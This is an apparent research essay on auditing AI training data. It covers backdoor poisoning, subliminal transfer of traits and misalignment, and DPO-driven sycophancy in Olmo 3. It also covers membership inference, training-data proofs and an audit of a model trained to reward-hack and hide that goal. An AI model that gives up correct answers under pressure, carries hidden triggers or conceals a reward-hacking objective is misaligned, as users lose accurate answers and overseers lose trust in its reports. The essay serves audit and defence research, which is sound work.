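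The auditor could repeat the sample 100 times to restore the original number of exposures, but Souly and colleagues didn't test this. Repetition did strengthen the effect of the most influential bad advice in experiments by Paulo and colleagues. However, a model trained on every document 100 times may differ from the target model in many other ways. Even if the retrained model did acquire the behavior, the auditor would see it only after entering the trigger phrase, and someone who knew the phrase could try it directly on the target model.

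Choosing the subset to preserve the average loss would not help, because documents this rare, like the 50 fee dialogues, barely affect the average.

Souly and colleagues studied only a few narrow behaviors, and more complex ones might need more documents. They did not test whether the behavior survives realistic post-training, and in one of their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened it. If more documents were needed, the two or three in the auditor's sample would fall even further short.

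Finding rare data without knowing the trigger may be possible when there is a clean model for comparison. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to behave maliciously after a hidden trigger. Without using the trigger, they compared the model's internal features before and after this training and picked out the new ones. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on these features. The planted examples came near the top, with a score of 0.946, where a perfect ranking would get 1. The method needs the model from before it was trained on the planted data and a score for every training example, so it requires searching the full dataset instead of a random sample.

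## Behaviors spread across the whole dataset

The 250 planted documents were rare, but anyone who read one would notice the gibberish. When the cause of a behavior is spread across the whole dataset, no single example stands out. The best-documented case in a real language model arose during training on pairs of responses.

### Learning from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to an older approach. That approach first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. DPO pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference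 Optimization* (2025) derives its loss roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a reward r(x, y) measures how good response y is for prompt x. The probability that people prefer the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).
2. Let π_ref be the model before this training. The best model for the reward, with a penalty for moving away from π_ref, gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). A larger β means a stronger penalty.
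3. Solving for the reward gives β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
4. That term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The loss for a pair is therefore

−ln σ( β · ln[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · ln[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Before training, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the chosen response a 50% chance of being preferred. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, that chance rises to 80%.

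The loss depends only on the contrast between the two responses, so the model learns whatever tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. Developers want that difference to be quality, but if chosen responses also tend to be slightly more deferential, training can strengthen deference too, even if no single pair is about deference.

### Traits in data that doesn't mention them

A model can even learn a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated this with a teacher model and a student model:

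1. They gave a model a trait, such as a love of owls, by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher generated data on an unrelated task, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. The researchers filtered out everything that had the wrong format or referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on the remaining data to obtain the student, and tested it for the trait.

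The students acquired their teachers' preferences for various animals and trees. In one test, students named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without data from the teacher that preferred owls, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The study later appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

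Misalignment spread in the same way. A teacher that became misaligned through training on insecure code wrote reasoning for math problems. The researchers kept only the reasoning that was correct and looked aligned, but the student trained on it still became misaligned.

The researchers then looked for the traits in the data by reading many examples and asking language models to classify them. Neither method reliably revealed the traits. An auditor who read every example in such a dataset would probably find nothing wrong.

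The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. In a simplified version for a model with a single output, the student starts at parameters θ₀ and the teacher is at θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. A small training step that reduces this difference moves the student by η(g · δ)g, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with δ, the direction to the teacher, is η(g · δ)², which can't be negative. So the step never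 leads away from the teacher, whatever the input, and it leads toward the teacher whenever the outputs differ. If the two models start far apart, the square is replaced by a product of two different numbers, which can have either sign.

The theorem covers one very small training step, and a student can move toward its teacher without showing a particular trait. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that the mechanism is still unclear and that traits such as a favorite animal are simplistic.

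### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin trainable matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

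Students were trained on 10,000 number sequences at different ranks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

Whether the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. In one test at rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. Someone who tested the student without the default prompt could have concluded that the trait was absent.

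Other results suggest that LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary for it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the student's embedding matrix, the table of vectors that represents its tokens. This strengthened the effect and produced it in models that had shown none with the usual LoRA setup. Full fine-tuning can also transmit animal preferences, given a well-chosen learning rate and hundreds of thousands of number sequences instead of 10,000.

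The dispute matters to an auditor who wants to retrain a model. LoRA takes less memory than full fine-tuning, so an auditor might use it even if the developer did not. The retrained model could then acquire a trait that the target model lacks, or fail to acquire one that it has, even though both were trained on the same data.

### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general mechanism. They describe a behavior by a system prompt s that would bring it about, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. They then assume that the log probability of a response r to a prompt p, given s, is approximately a dot product of two vectors,

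ln P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

The vector φ(s) depends only on the system prompt s, and ψ(p, r) depends only on the training example (p, r). About 10,000 dimensions are enough for a good approximation of real models. Let v be φ(s) minus the vector for an empty system prompt. An example favors the behavior if v · ψ(p, r) is positive.

For most examples this number is close to zero, because they have nothing to do with the behavior. But fine-tuning moves the model roughly along the sum of the example vectors, so small tendencies accumulate. Suppose the number averages 0.01 across the examples in a dataset, with a standard deviation of 1. About 50.4% of the examples push the model toward the behavior and 49.6% push it away, so reading them one at a time would reveal nothing. Over 250,000 examples, however, the numbers add up to 2,500, which is five times the standard error of 500.

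The argument is an approximation. One of its premises is that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's default φ and leaves the example vectors nearly unchanged. Lecture notes on the work by Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, call this premise a working hypothesis.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea with a method called logit-linear selection. For each preference pair, it computes

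score = [ln P(r⁺ | s, p) − ln P(r⁺ | p)] − [ln P(r⁻ | s, p) − ln P(r⁻ | p)].

The score is the change the system prompt causes in the log probability of the chosen response, minus the change it causes in that of the rejected response. If an instruction to answer in Spanish raises the log probability of an English chosen response by 0.3 and lowers that of the rejected response by 0.1, the score is 0.4. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them without the system prompt.

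The pairs came from ordinary preference datasets, and the researchers removed any pairs directly related to the target behavior. Students still learned to prefer a certain animal, to answer in a language absent from the data, or to adopt the persona of an evil ruler. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same subsets also produced these behaviors in models with different architectures. Transfer between models may therefore be easier with preference data than with number sequences. Hu and colleagues note similar transfer from teacher-written data when the prompts cover many topics.

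A selected subset can therefore teach a behavior that the full dataset does not. Suppose the scores for some behavior follow a bell curve centered on zero, so the full dataset pushes the model neither way on balance. The top 5% of pairs would still all push in the same direction, with an average score about two standard deviations above zero.

### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the tendency of the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to give up a correct answer when a user objects. It found a cause that was spread across the training data and that nobody had planted. The model first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, all of which it could get right. The user then challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that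 an expert disagrees. The researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses. It rose to 32% after DPO and stayed at about that level through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

The rise depends on how the user objects. With six additional messages that named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so there was hardly any room for an increase.

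The DPO dataset has 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models raised the rate to at least 35%, while training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised it to 21%.

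On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6% of the time. The student ended up much more sycophantic than either teacher, which makes sense if DPO amplifies the difference between them. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21%. Six other training methods that use preference pairs or similar contrasts raised it at least as much as DPO did.

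To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones. Training on the same prompts and responses now lowered the rate from 12% to 0.6%. The swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full MMLU test from 56% to 39%, partly because the model more often failed to give a readable answer. But it still answered the questions in the sycophancy test correctly before the user objected, so a loss of knowledge doesn't explain why it gave in less often.

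They also trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained about 76% of the variation in the students' rates. In one pair that doesn't fit this pattern, Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% compared with 6.7%), yet training the student to prefer Qwen3-14B's responses raised the student's rate to 24.5%. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models may also teach a student to give in.

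### The search for responsible pairs

If a few pairs had taught the model to give in when a user objects, it should be possible to find them. A user can object to an answer only in a conversation with more than one exchange, and such conversations make up only 4% of the dataset. Blank and colleagues searched them for phrases that signal a correction, then had a language model check the 257 candidates. The user corrected a fact in only 11, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of those.

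The model might instead have learned a general preference for agreeing with users. To check this, the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate how strongly each response in the dataset endorsed the user's view. It found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Someone who judged the dataset by its content would expect it to make a model less sycophantic.

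Blank and colleagues then tried to filter the data with a method that had worked on an earlier model. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri developed it in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* to study a side effect of DPO in Olmo 2. After DPO, that model complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The method has three steps:

1. Collect prompts on which the model behaves differently before and after DPO. Compute the average internal activations for the new response and subtract those for the old one. The average of these differences over all the prompts is the probe.
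2. For each training pair, subtract the average activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen response.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference points in the same direction as the probe.

The method resembles the gradient-free shortcuts of Kowal and colleagues, which approximate their full method to first order. The table compares the results of retraining the two models without the highest-ranked pairs.

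| | Harmful compliance in Olmo 2 | Giving in to objections in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 378,000 | 260,000 |
| Pairs removed | 30,000 (8%) | up to 60,000 (23%) |
| Effect on the behavior | 63% lower | no clear reduction |

The content of the pairs probably explains the difference. In the highest-ranked Olmo 2 pairs, the prompt asked for something crude or harmful, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused, so the pairs openly demonstrated the unwanted behavior. Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing the pairs, cut the behavior by 78%. Rankings based on gradients and on a language model's judgment also reduced it, but by less than the probe did at 30,000 pairs.

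The failure on Olmo 3 is weaker evidence of a diffuse cause than it may seem. Removing 60,000 pairs at random would leave about 96,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, which is enough to produce the full effect. The probe therefore did no better than random removal would have, either because there were no especially influential pairs or because it failed to find them. Blank and colleagues also changed the method slightly by computing the activations for the new and old responses with two different versions of the model, whereas Goodfire used the pre-DPO version for both.

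A second test supports the conclusion that the cause is spread across the dataset. Blank and colleagues used logit-linear selection to pick the 25,000 Qwen pairs that should increase sycophancy most. With Olmo 3's training settings, these pairs made a student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. With Aden-Ali and colleagues' more aggressive settings, the difference was less than three percentage points. The method worked on another preference dataset, so a general failure of the method doesn't explain these results.

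But the score depends on how well the system prompt elicits the behavior. An instruction to yield to social pressure raised the rate of changed answers from 22.6% to 38.6%, while an instruction to be "extremely sycophantic" raised it by only 0.8 points. An auditor who chose the second, more obvious instruction would have scored pairs with a prompt that barely increased the behavior.

### What a random subset would have shown

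Blank and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the pairs from the two Qwen models.

| Pairs used for DPO | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 random Qwen pairs | 14.3% |
| 20,000 random Qwen pairs | 17.9% |
| 50,000 random Qwen pairs | 27.3% |
| 75,000 random Qwen pairs | 31.1% |
| 100,000 random Qwen pairs | 33.0% |
| *The full dataset of 260,000 pairs* | *31.6%* |

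An auditor who retrained on 10,000 pairs would probably have wrongly cleared the dataset. Training on that many raises the rate by less than two percentage points, compared with 19 for the full dataset. In a test of 1,000 conversations, the expected difference would be 18 conversations, little more than the standard error of 15. A random 10,000 pairs from the full dataset would probably produce an even smaller rise, because about half of them would come from the part with the weaker effect. By contrast, a random 5% of the bad career advice data in the previous section was enough to produce the whole effect.

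A developer who tried to make the model less sycophantic by deleting data could remove 185,000 pairs, just over 70% of the dataset, and see no improvement, because the remaining 75,000 reproduce the effect. Those 75,000 are sufficient for the behavior, but no particular pair among them seems to be necessary. Blank and colleagues showed this only for a subset drawn from the Qwen half, and didn't test a random 75,000 from the whole dataset.

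It isn't clear whether the model needs that many different pairs or just that much training. Each run went through its subset once, so the run with 75,000 pairs had 7.5 times as many updates as the run with 10,000. Sycophancy grew with subset size in much the same way as the model's ability to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, and a longer run could increase both. Making 7.5 passes over the same 10,000 pairs would separate the two explanations. If that produced a sycophancy rate near 31%, a small random subset could reveal the behavior, provided the auditor trained on it for long enough.

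Even without that test, an auditor could notice a warning sign by training on small subsets. A random sample preserves the average direction of a diffuse signal, although it would miss most planted documents. An auditor who trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 pairs would see the rate climb from 14% to 18% to 27% and should suspect that more data would raise it further. But the auditor would have to think of measuring how the model responds to objections, and would find no reason to do so from reading the pairs.

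For this dataset, a record of which models wrote the responses is more informative than a sample of the responses. An auditor who knew that Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones could test both models and predict which way the student would change. Such records also helped with Olmo 2, whose DPO data came from 20 models. Removing the data from the worst four reduced harmful compliance by 84%, more than removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs did.

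### Describing the dataset as a whole

Some newer methods look for a signal in the dataset as a whole rather than in individual examples. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that best explains the data. If a teacher model with the prompt "You love cats" wrote a list of numbers, the same model should assign those numbers the highest probability when given that prompt. They prove that with unlimited data the teacher's own prompt minimizes the average loss, and that under mild conditions no other prompt does equally well.

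There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the method, SALVE, starts by training a "soft prompt" to make the data as probable as possible. A soft prompt is a list of 128 vectors that stands in for the words of a system prompt. SALVE then asks the model to put its system prompt into words. Because the model often gives a generic answer, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

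Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each of four datasets of 10,000 number sequences, generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17. Seven other prompt-search methods never succeeded, and most of them returned gibberish or generic instructions. SALVE also recovered descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment from preference data that logit-linear selection had picked to teach those traits, even when the selection used a different model.

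A prompt that names a trait doesn't prove the target model has it. SALVE found the teacher's trait even in datasets that had failed to transmit it to a student. It can also miss a trait. In two of the 20 runs it did so even though the signal was strong and a single sentence could describe the trait. The proof assumes that the model wrote the data under one prompt and that nobody filtered the results. In the Olmo 3 data, the chosen and rejected responses come from models of very different ability, so the prompt that best separates them might be a request for accurate, well-written answers.

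*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the signal in the weights instead. Its method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. It fine-tunes the same base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. A trait present in everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes from learning each task's skills should vary. STIFLE therefore takes the average change and, roughly, divides it in each direction by how much the changes vary.

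Suppose the trait contributes 1 unit to the average change with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill contributes 3 units with a standard deviation of 2. The average change points mostly toward the skill. Dividing each contribution by its variance gives 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait and 3/4 = 0.75 for the skill, so the resulting direction points almost entirely toward the trait. When the researchers exaggerated this direction in the model in their experiments with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers about other topics.

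Egan and colleagues stress that STIFLE always returns some direction but doesn't certify that the direction is a trait. It can also fail if the trait is tied to the skills that the data teaches. That could be a problem for sycophancy in Olmo 3, where the stronger teacher in the main pair was also more sycophantic. STIFLE also works by comparing several datasets, so a single preference dataset doesn't give it enough to compare.

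At Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri tried to discover unwanted behaviors without naming them in advance. They compared the change in the model's response to each of many ordinary test prompts with the difference between the two responses in each training pair, then grouped prompts and pairs that pointed in similar directions. One group contained harmful requests that Olmo 2 had begun to comply with, which is how the researchers noticed the problem. They don't claim that the method alone would have identified the role of the formatting instructions. The method also depends on the choice of test prompts. For Olmo 3, a set of single questions would have included no user who objects to a correct answer, so no group would have directly shown the change in how the model handles objections.

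## What an outside auditor can check

The researchers in the attribution experiments had the full dataset, the weights and the means to retrain. An outside auditor may have none of these. Suppose the shop gives its auditor 1,000 of its 100,000 dialogues, with a score for how much each one contributed to the invented fees. The auditor needs to know whether the chatbot was trained on these dialogues, whether the shop left anything out, and whether the scores are right. The chatbot could also have a fault that nobody has thought to ask about.

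### Testing whether a model trained on a text

Language models tend to give a higher probability to text they trained on than to similar text they didn't. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a document was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a guess is not evidence unless the test has a low false positive rate. To measure that rate, someone would have to observe a version of the model that had not trained on the document. Outsiders don't know exactly what is in the training set, and nobody can cheaply retrain a large model.

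Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use a calibration set instead, a collection of similar documents that were definitely not in the training data. Their method splits each document into passages and measures how well the model predicts each one. It then combines the results in a way that lets a few strongly recognized passages dominate the document's score. Three tests use these scores:

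- For a single document, the test counts how many of the n calibration documents score at least as high. If there are c of them, the p-value is (c + 1)/(n + 1). A document that outscores all 99 calibration documents has a p-value of 0.01.
- For a whole collection, the test compares the distribution of its scores with that of the calibration set. It then shuffles the documents between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference.
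- To list suspicious documents, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank r at which the p-value is at most r · q/m. The list contains every document up to that rank. On average, at most a share q of the listed documents are false accusations.

The third test needs a large calibration set. With 100 documents and q = 10%, a single document that stands out needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 999 calibration documents.

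The error guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning a document the model never trained on is as likely as any calibration document to land at any given rank. Niu and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of outcomes differ from this ideal by at most δ, each error limit rises by at most δ. With δ = 0.2, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% could be wrong up to 25% of the time.

The tests used scientific papers from pre-training, and synthetic texts and medical records from fine-tuning. In the last two columns of the table, half of the documents in each collection were training data.

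| Data | Training documents detected, at 1% false positives | Collections detected | Training documents listed, at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 15.6% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic texts | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical records | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

Collections are much easier to detect than individual documents because weak evidence from each document adds up. If the shop claims it deleted the 50 fee dialogues before training, the auditor can test all 50. If the chatbot trained on them, about 27 would exceed the 1% threshold if the test works as well as it did on medical records, and about eight would if it works as well as it did on scientific papers. If the shop told the truth, the expected number would be 0.5.

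That comparison is fair only if the calibration dialogues also contain the invented fee. A chatbot that learned about the fee elsewhere would predict dialogues containing it unusually well, even without having trained on them. If the calibration dialogues lacked the fee, this would look like proof of training. In an experiment on the medical records, a calibration set with too many long answers pushed the share of false accusations above 10% in collections where few records were training data.

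An honest developer can solve this problem by setting aside a random part of the data before training. But an auditor who doesn't trust the developer can't trust that set either. If the developer secretly trained on those documents, they would also score high, and the other training documents wouldn't stand out. Zhang and colleagues recommend evidence that doesn't depend on this comparison, such as canaries, which are texts that a data owner plants in the data before training. For example, an owner could draw one code at random from 1,000 and publish it with the data. A model that wasn't trained on the data would have only a 0.1% chance of assigning that code the highest probability of the 1,000.

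These tests can support the claim that a model trained on certain data, but a negative result is weak evidence that it didn't. The third test listed only 11% to 13% of the papers in a collection even when all of them were training data. An auditor can also test only documents they already have, so no membership test can show that the shop's 1,000 dialogues are all of the training data.

### Proofs of training data

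To find out what a developer left out, an auditor needs evidence about the training run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces an auditor that a certain dataset produced certain weights. The developer hands over a transcript with the data in order, the code, the settings and the weights saved at regular checkpoints. The auditor then runs several checks:

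1. The starting weights and the order of the data must follow from a seed computed from the dataset itself. Changing a single character gives a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
2. Models temporarily memorize what they have just seen. The loss on each segment of the data, compared with the loss on unused data, should therefore drop most at the checkpoint right after that segment.
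3. The distance the weights move between checkpoints should have no unexplained jumps.
4. The auditor retrains a few suspicious segments and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

The first two checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the training run if the auditor tests 1% of the data. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, the memorization check could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

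Undeclared additions are harder to detect because the auditor can't test for memorization of text they have never seen. In one test, adding about 25 million tokens of computer code, 5% of a segment, caused a visible jump in the weights but didn't show up in the memorization check. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 planted documents like those in the poisoning experiments would amount to 1% of that addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions and therefore can't find planted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the seed has to be computed from the data before training starts.

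Proving that a model trained on a dataset does not prove that it trained on nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains on a private dataset before continuing on the declared one. Every training step on the declared dataset can be genuine, so the auditor also has to check the initial weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to verify that a model did not train on given data as a problem for future research.

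### A record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses both problems by producing the evidence during training. For every update, the system records a fingerprint of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. The weight fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so the developer can't insert an extra step between them. A random 1% of the updates are rerun to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. On a model with two billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory.

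Fraud is easier to catch when it involves more false updates. If only the repeated updates can expose it, the probability that k false updates all go undetected is 0.99^k. A developer who adds 250 undeclared documents gets caught about 92% of the time if they are spread over 250 updates, but only about 10% of the time if they are packed into ten. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the undeclared data was spread evenly over training. An auditor worried about concentrated additions could demand that the system repeat more updates, which would slow training further.

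The guarantee also depends on a program that runs on the developer's own computers. The theoretical version uses cryptographic proofs for this part. To save time, the practical version uses a deliberately obscured program and assumes the developer can't imitate or alter it. This assumption is reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one of the system's intended uses, but a company with a lot to hide could put considerable effort into breaking the program.

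Even a perfect training record only identifies which text was used. If the shop promised not to train on the 50 fee dialogues and trained on paraphrases of them instead, a search for the originals would find nothing. An auditor also can't tell from a complete and accurate list of the data what the model learned from it, especially if the cause of a behavior is spread across many examples.

### Checking a table of attributions

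The auditor also has to check the table of scores. Computing it by retraining can take thousands of runs, as with datamodels, so the auditor can't simply repeat the work. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, study this situation as an exchange between a prover, who has plenty of computing power and supplies the scores, and a verifier, who can do only a limited number of training runs and doesn't trust the prover.

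Both sides agree in advance on the training set, the training procedure and a measurement f, such as whether the chatbot invents fees. Like a datamodel, the table predicts f for a random subset of the data by adding up the scores of the examples in it, but it also subtracts the scores of the examples left out. The mean squared error of these predictions over random subsets measures the table's quality.

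The verifier could train models on some random subsets and calculate this error. Estimating it to within ε takes about 1/ε² models, however large the dataset is. But a prover can cheat this check. Suppose the prover is a company that pays people for their data in proportion to the scores. It could compute the correct scores, halve them all, and pay half as much. The error would rise, but the verifier doesn't know how low it should have been.

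For example, suppose the subsets are random halves of the data, the best possible scores leave an error of 0.01, and the squares of those scores add up to 0.16. Halving the scores adds a quarter of 0.16, or 0.04, to the error, which raises it to 0.05. A table that reported the best possible scores would have the same error if the measurement were harder to predict and no linear formula could do better than 0.05. The verifier can't distinguish the two cases by the error alone.

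The verifier therefore needs to know the lowest error that any table could achieve. Karchmer and colleagues build on a 2022 method by Saunshi and colleagues that estimates this number without finding the best scores. It trains models on pairs of related subsets. The second subset keeps each example's status from the first with probability ρ and otherwise draws it again at random. The average product of the two measurements is then

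h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

B₁ is the variation that comes from examples acting separately, which a linear formula can capture. B₂ comes from pairs of examples that matter only in combination, and later terms come from larger groups. Measuring h at a few small values of ρ gives estimates of B₀ and B₁. The lowest error a linear formula can achieve is h(1) − B₀ − B₁, where h(1) is the total.

This takes about 1/ε³ training runs, so the verifier leaves most of the work to the prover:

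1. The verifier sends the prover a list of about 1/ε³ subsets, each with a seed, and secretly marks about 1/ε² of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on every subset and returns the models together with the table of scores.
3. The verifier retrains the marked models and stops if any of them doesn't match.
4. The verifier uses the prover's models to estimate the lowest possible error, and trains about 1/ε² models of its own on new subsets to estimate the table's actual error.
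5. If the actual error is close enough to the lowest possible one, the verifier accepts the table.

The protocol has two guarantees, each of which fails with probability at most δ. Completeness means the verifier accepts the table of an honest prover who found the best scores. Soundness means the verifier does not accept a table whose error is more than ε above the lowest possible, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has. A prover who returns many false models will probably get caught in step 3, and one who returns only a few can't change the estimate of the lowest error by much.

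This protocol tests the scores themselves. A cryptographic proof would show only that the prover ran the agreed program, which could still have produced poor scores if the subsets were badly chosen.

### What an accepted table leaves open

An accepted table is close to the best linear one, but even the best linear table may predict poorly. Suppose again that the fee habit forms whenever the training data contains at least 20 of the 50 fee dialogues, and let f be +1 if the chatbot has the habit and −1 if it doesn't. About 94% of random halves of the data produce the habit. The best linear formula gives each fee dialogue a score of about 0.033 and every other dialogue zero. It explains only a quarter of the variation in f, because the habit depends on how many fee dialogues are included, not on any particular one. The verifier would accept this table, though the estimate of the lowest possible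 error would show that it predicts badly.

The tolerance ε also applies to the scores as a whole, so a prover can falsify individual scores without exceeding it. With random halves, the added error is the sum of the squared changes to the scores. The table shows how small ε must be to rule out three ways of falsifying the fee dialogues' scores, and the resulting value of 1/ε².

| Change to the best scores | Added error | 1/ε² |
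|---|---|---|
| All set to zero | 0.056 | about 320 |
| All halved | 0.014 | about 5,100 |
| One fee dialogue set to zero | 0.0011 | about 800,000 |

With ε = 0.1, the verifier could accept a table in which every score is zero. To make sure the shop hasn't hidden the role of one dialogue, the auditor would need more training runs than there are dialogues. An auditor who already suspected that dialogue could check it much more easily by removing it and retraining.

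The protocol also takes the training set as given, so it can't reveal undeclared data. Karchmer and colleagues show that the verifier can check tables for many measurements at once with only slightly more training runs, but the accepted tables can't support a claim that the model lacks a disposition nobody measured.

### What the retraining would cost

A larger dataset increases the compute needed for each training run but not the number of runs. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 requires about 100 runs and ε = 0.01 requires about 10,000.

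Training a seven-billion-parameter model on a random half of Olmo 3's 5.93-trillion-token pre-training mix would cost roughly $170,000. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 1.2 × 10²³ operations for this run. That is about 86,000 chip-hours, assuming a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A hundred runs would cost about $17 million, and 10,000 would cost about $1.7 billion. A model with ten times as many parameters would cost ten times as much.

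The proof's constants raise the cost further, because the verifier must estimate the table's error to within ε/4. With ε = 0.1, 99% overall confidence and squared errors between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives about 5,300 training runs for that step alone, or about $900 million. The prover would have to train even more models. The protocol is therefore too expensive for any ordinary auditor to use on pre-training, and a developer would have little reason to take part.

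Fine-tuning is more realistic, because each run takes a tiny fraction of that computation. An auditor could do several hundred runs on the shop's dialogues, though probably not 800,000. The verifier would also need to reproduce the prover's models, and training on graphics chips often gives slightly different weights each time. Karchmer and colleagues suggest checking that the models' outputs or losses match within a tolerance instead, but a dishonest prover could try to hide small changes within that tolerance.

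### Searching for a behavior nobody has named

The checks so far all start from a known dataset or measurement. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a behavior without being told what to look for. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

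Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped, and a team that knows the answer can't redo the audit. In July 2025, the AI company Anthropic repeated the audit with AI agents instead of people, since an agent can start from scratch any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early guess. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

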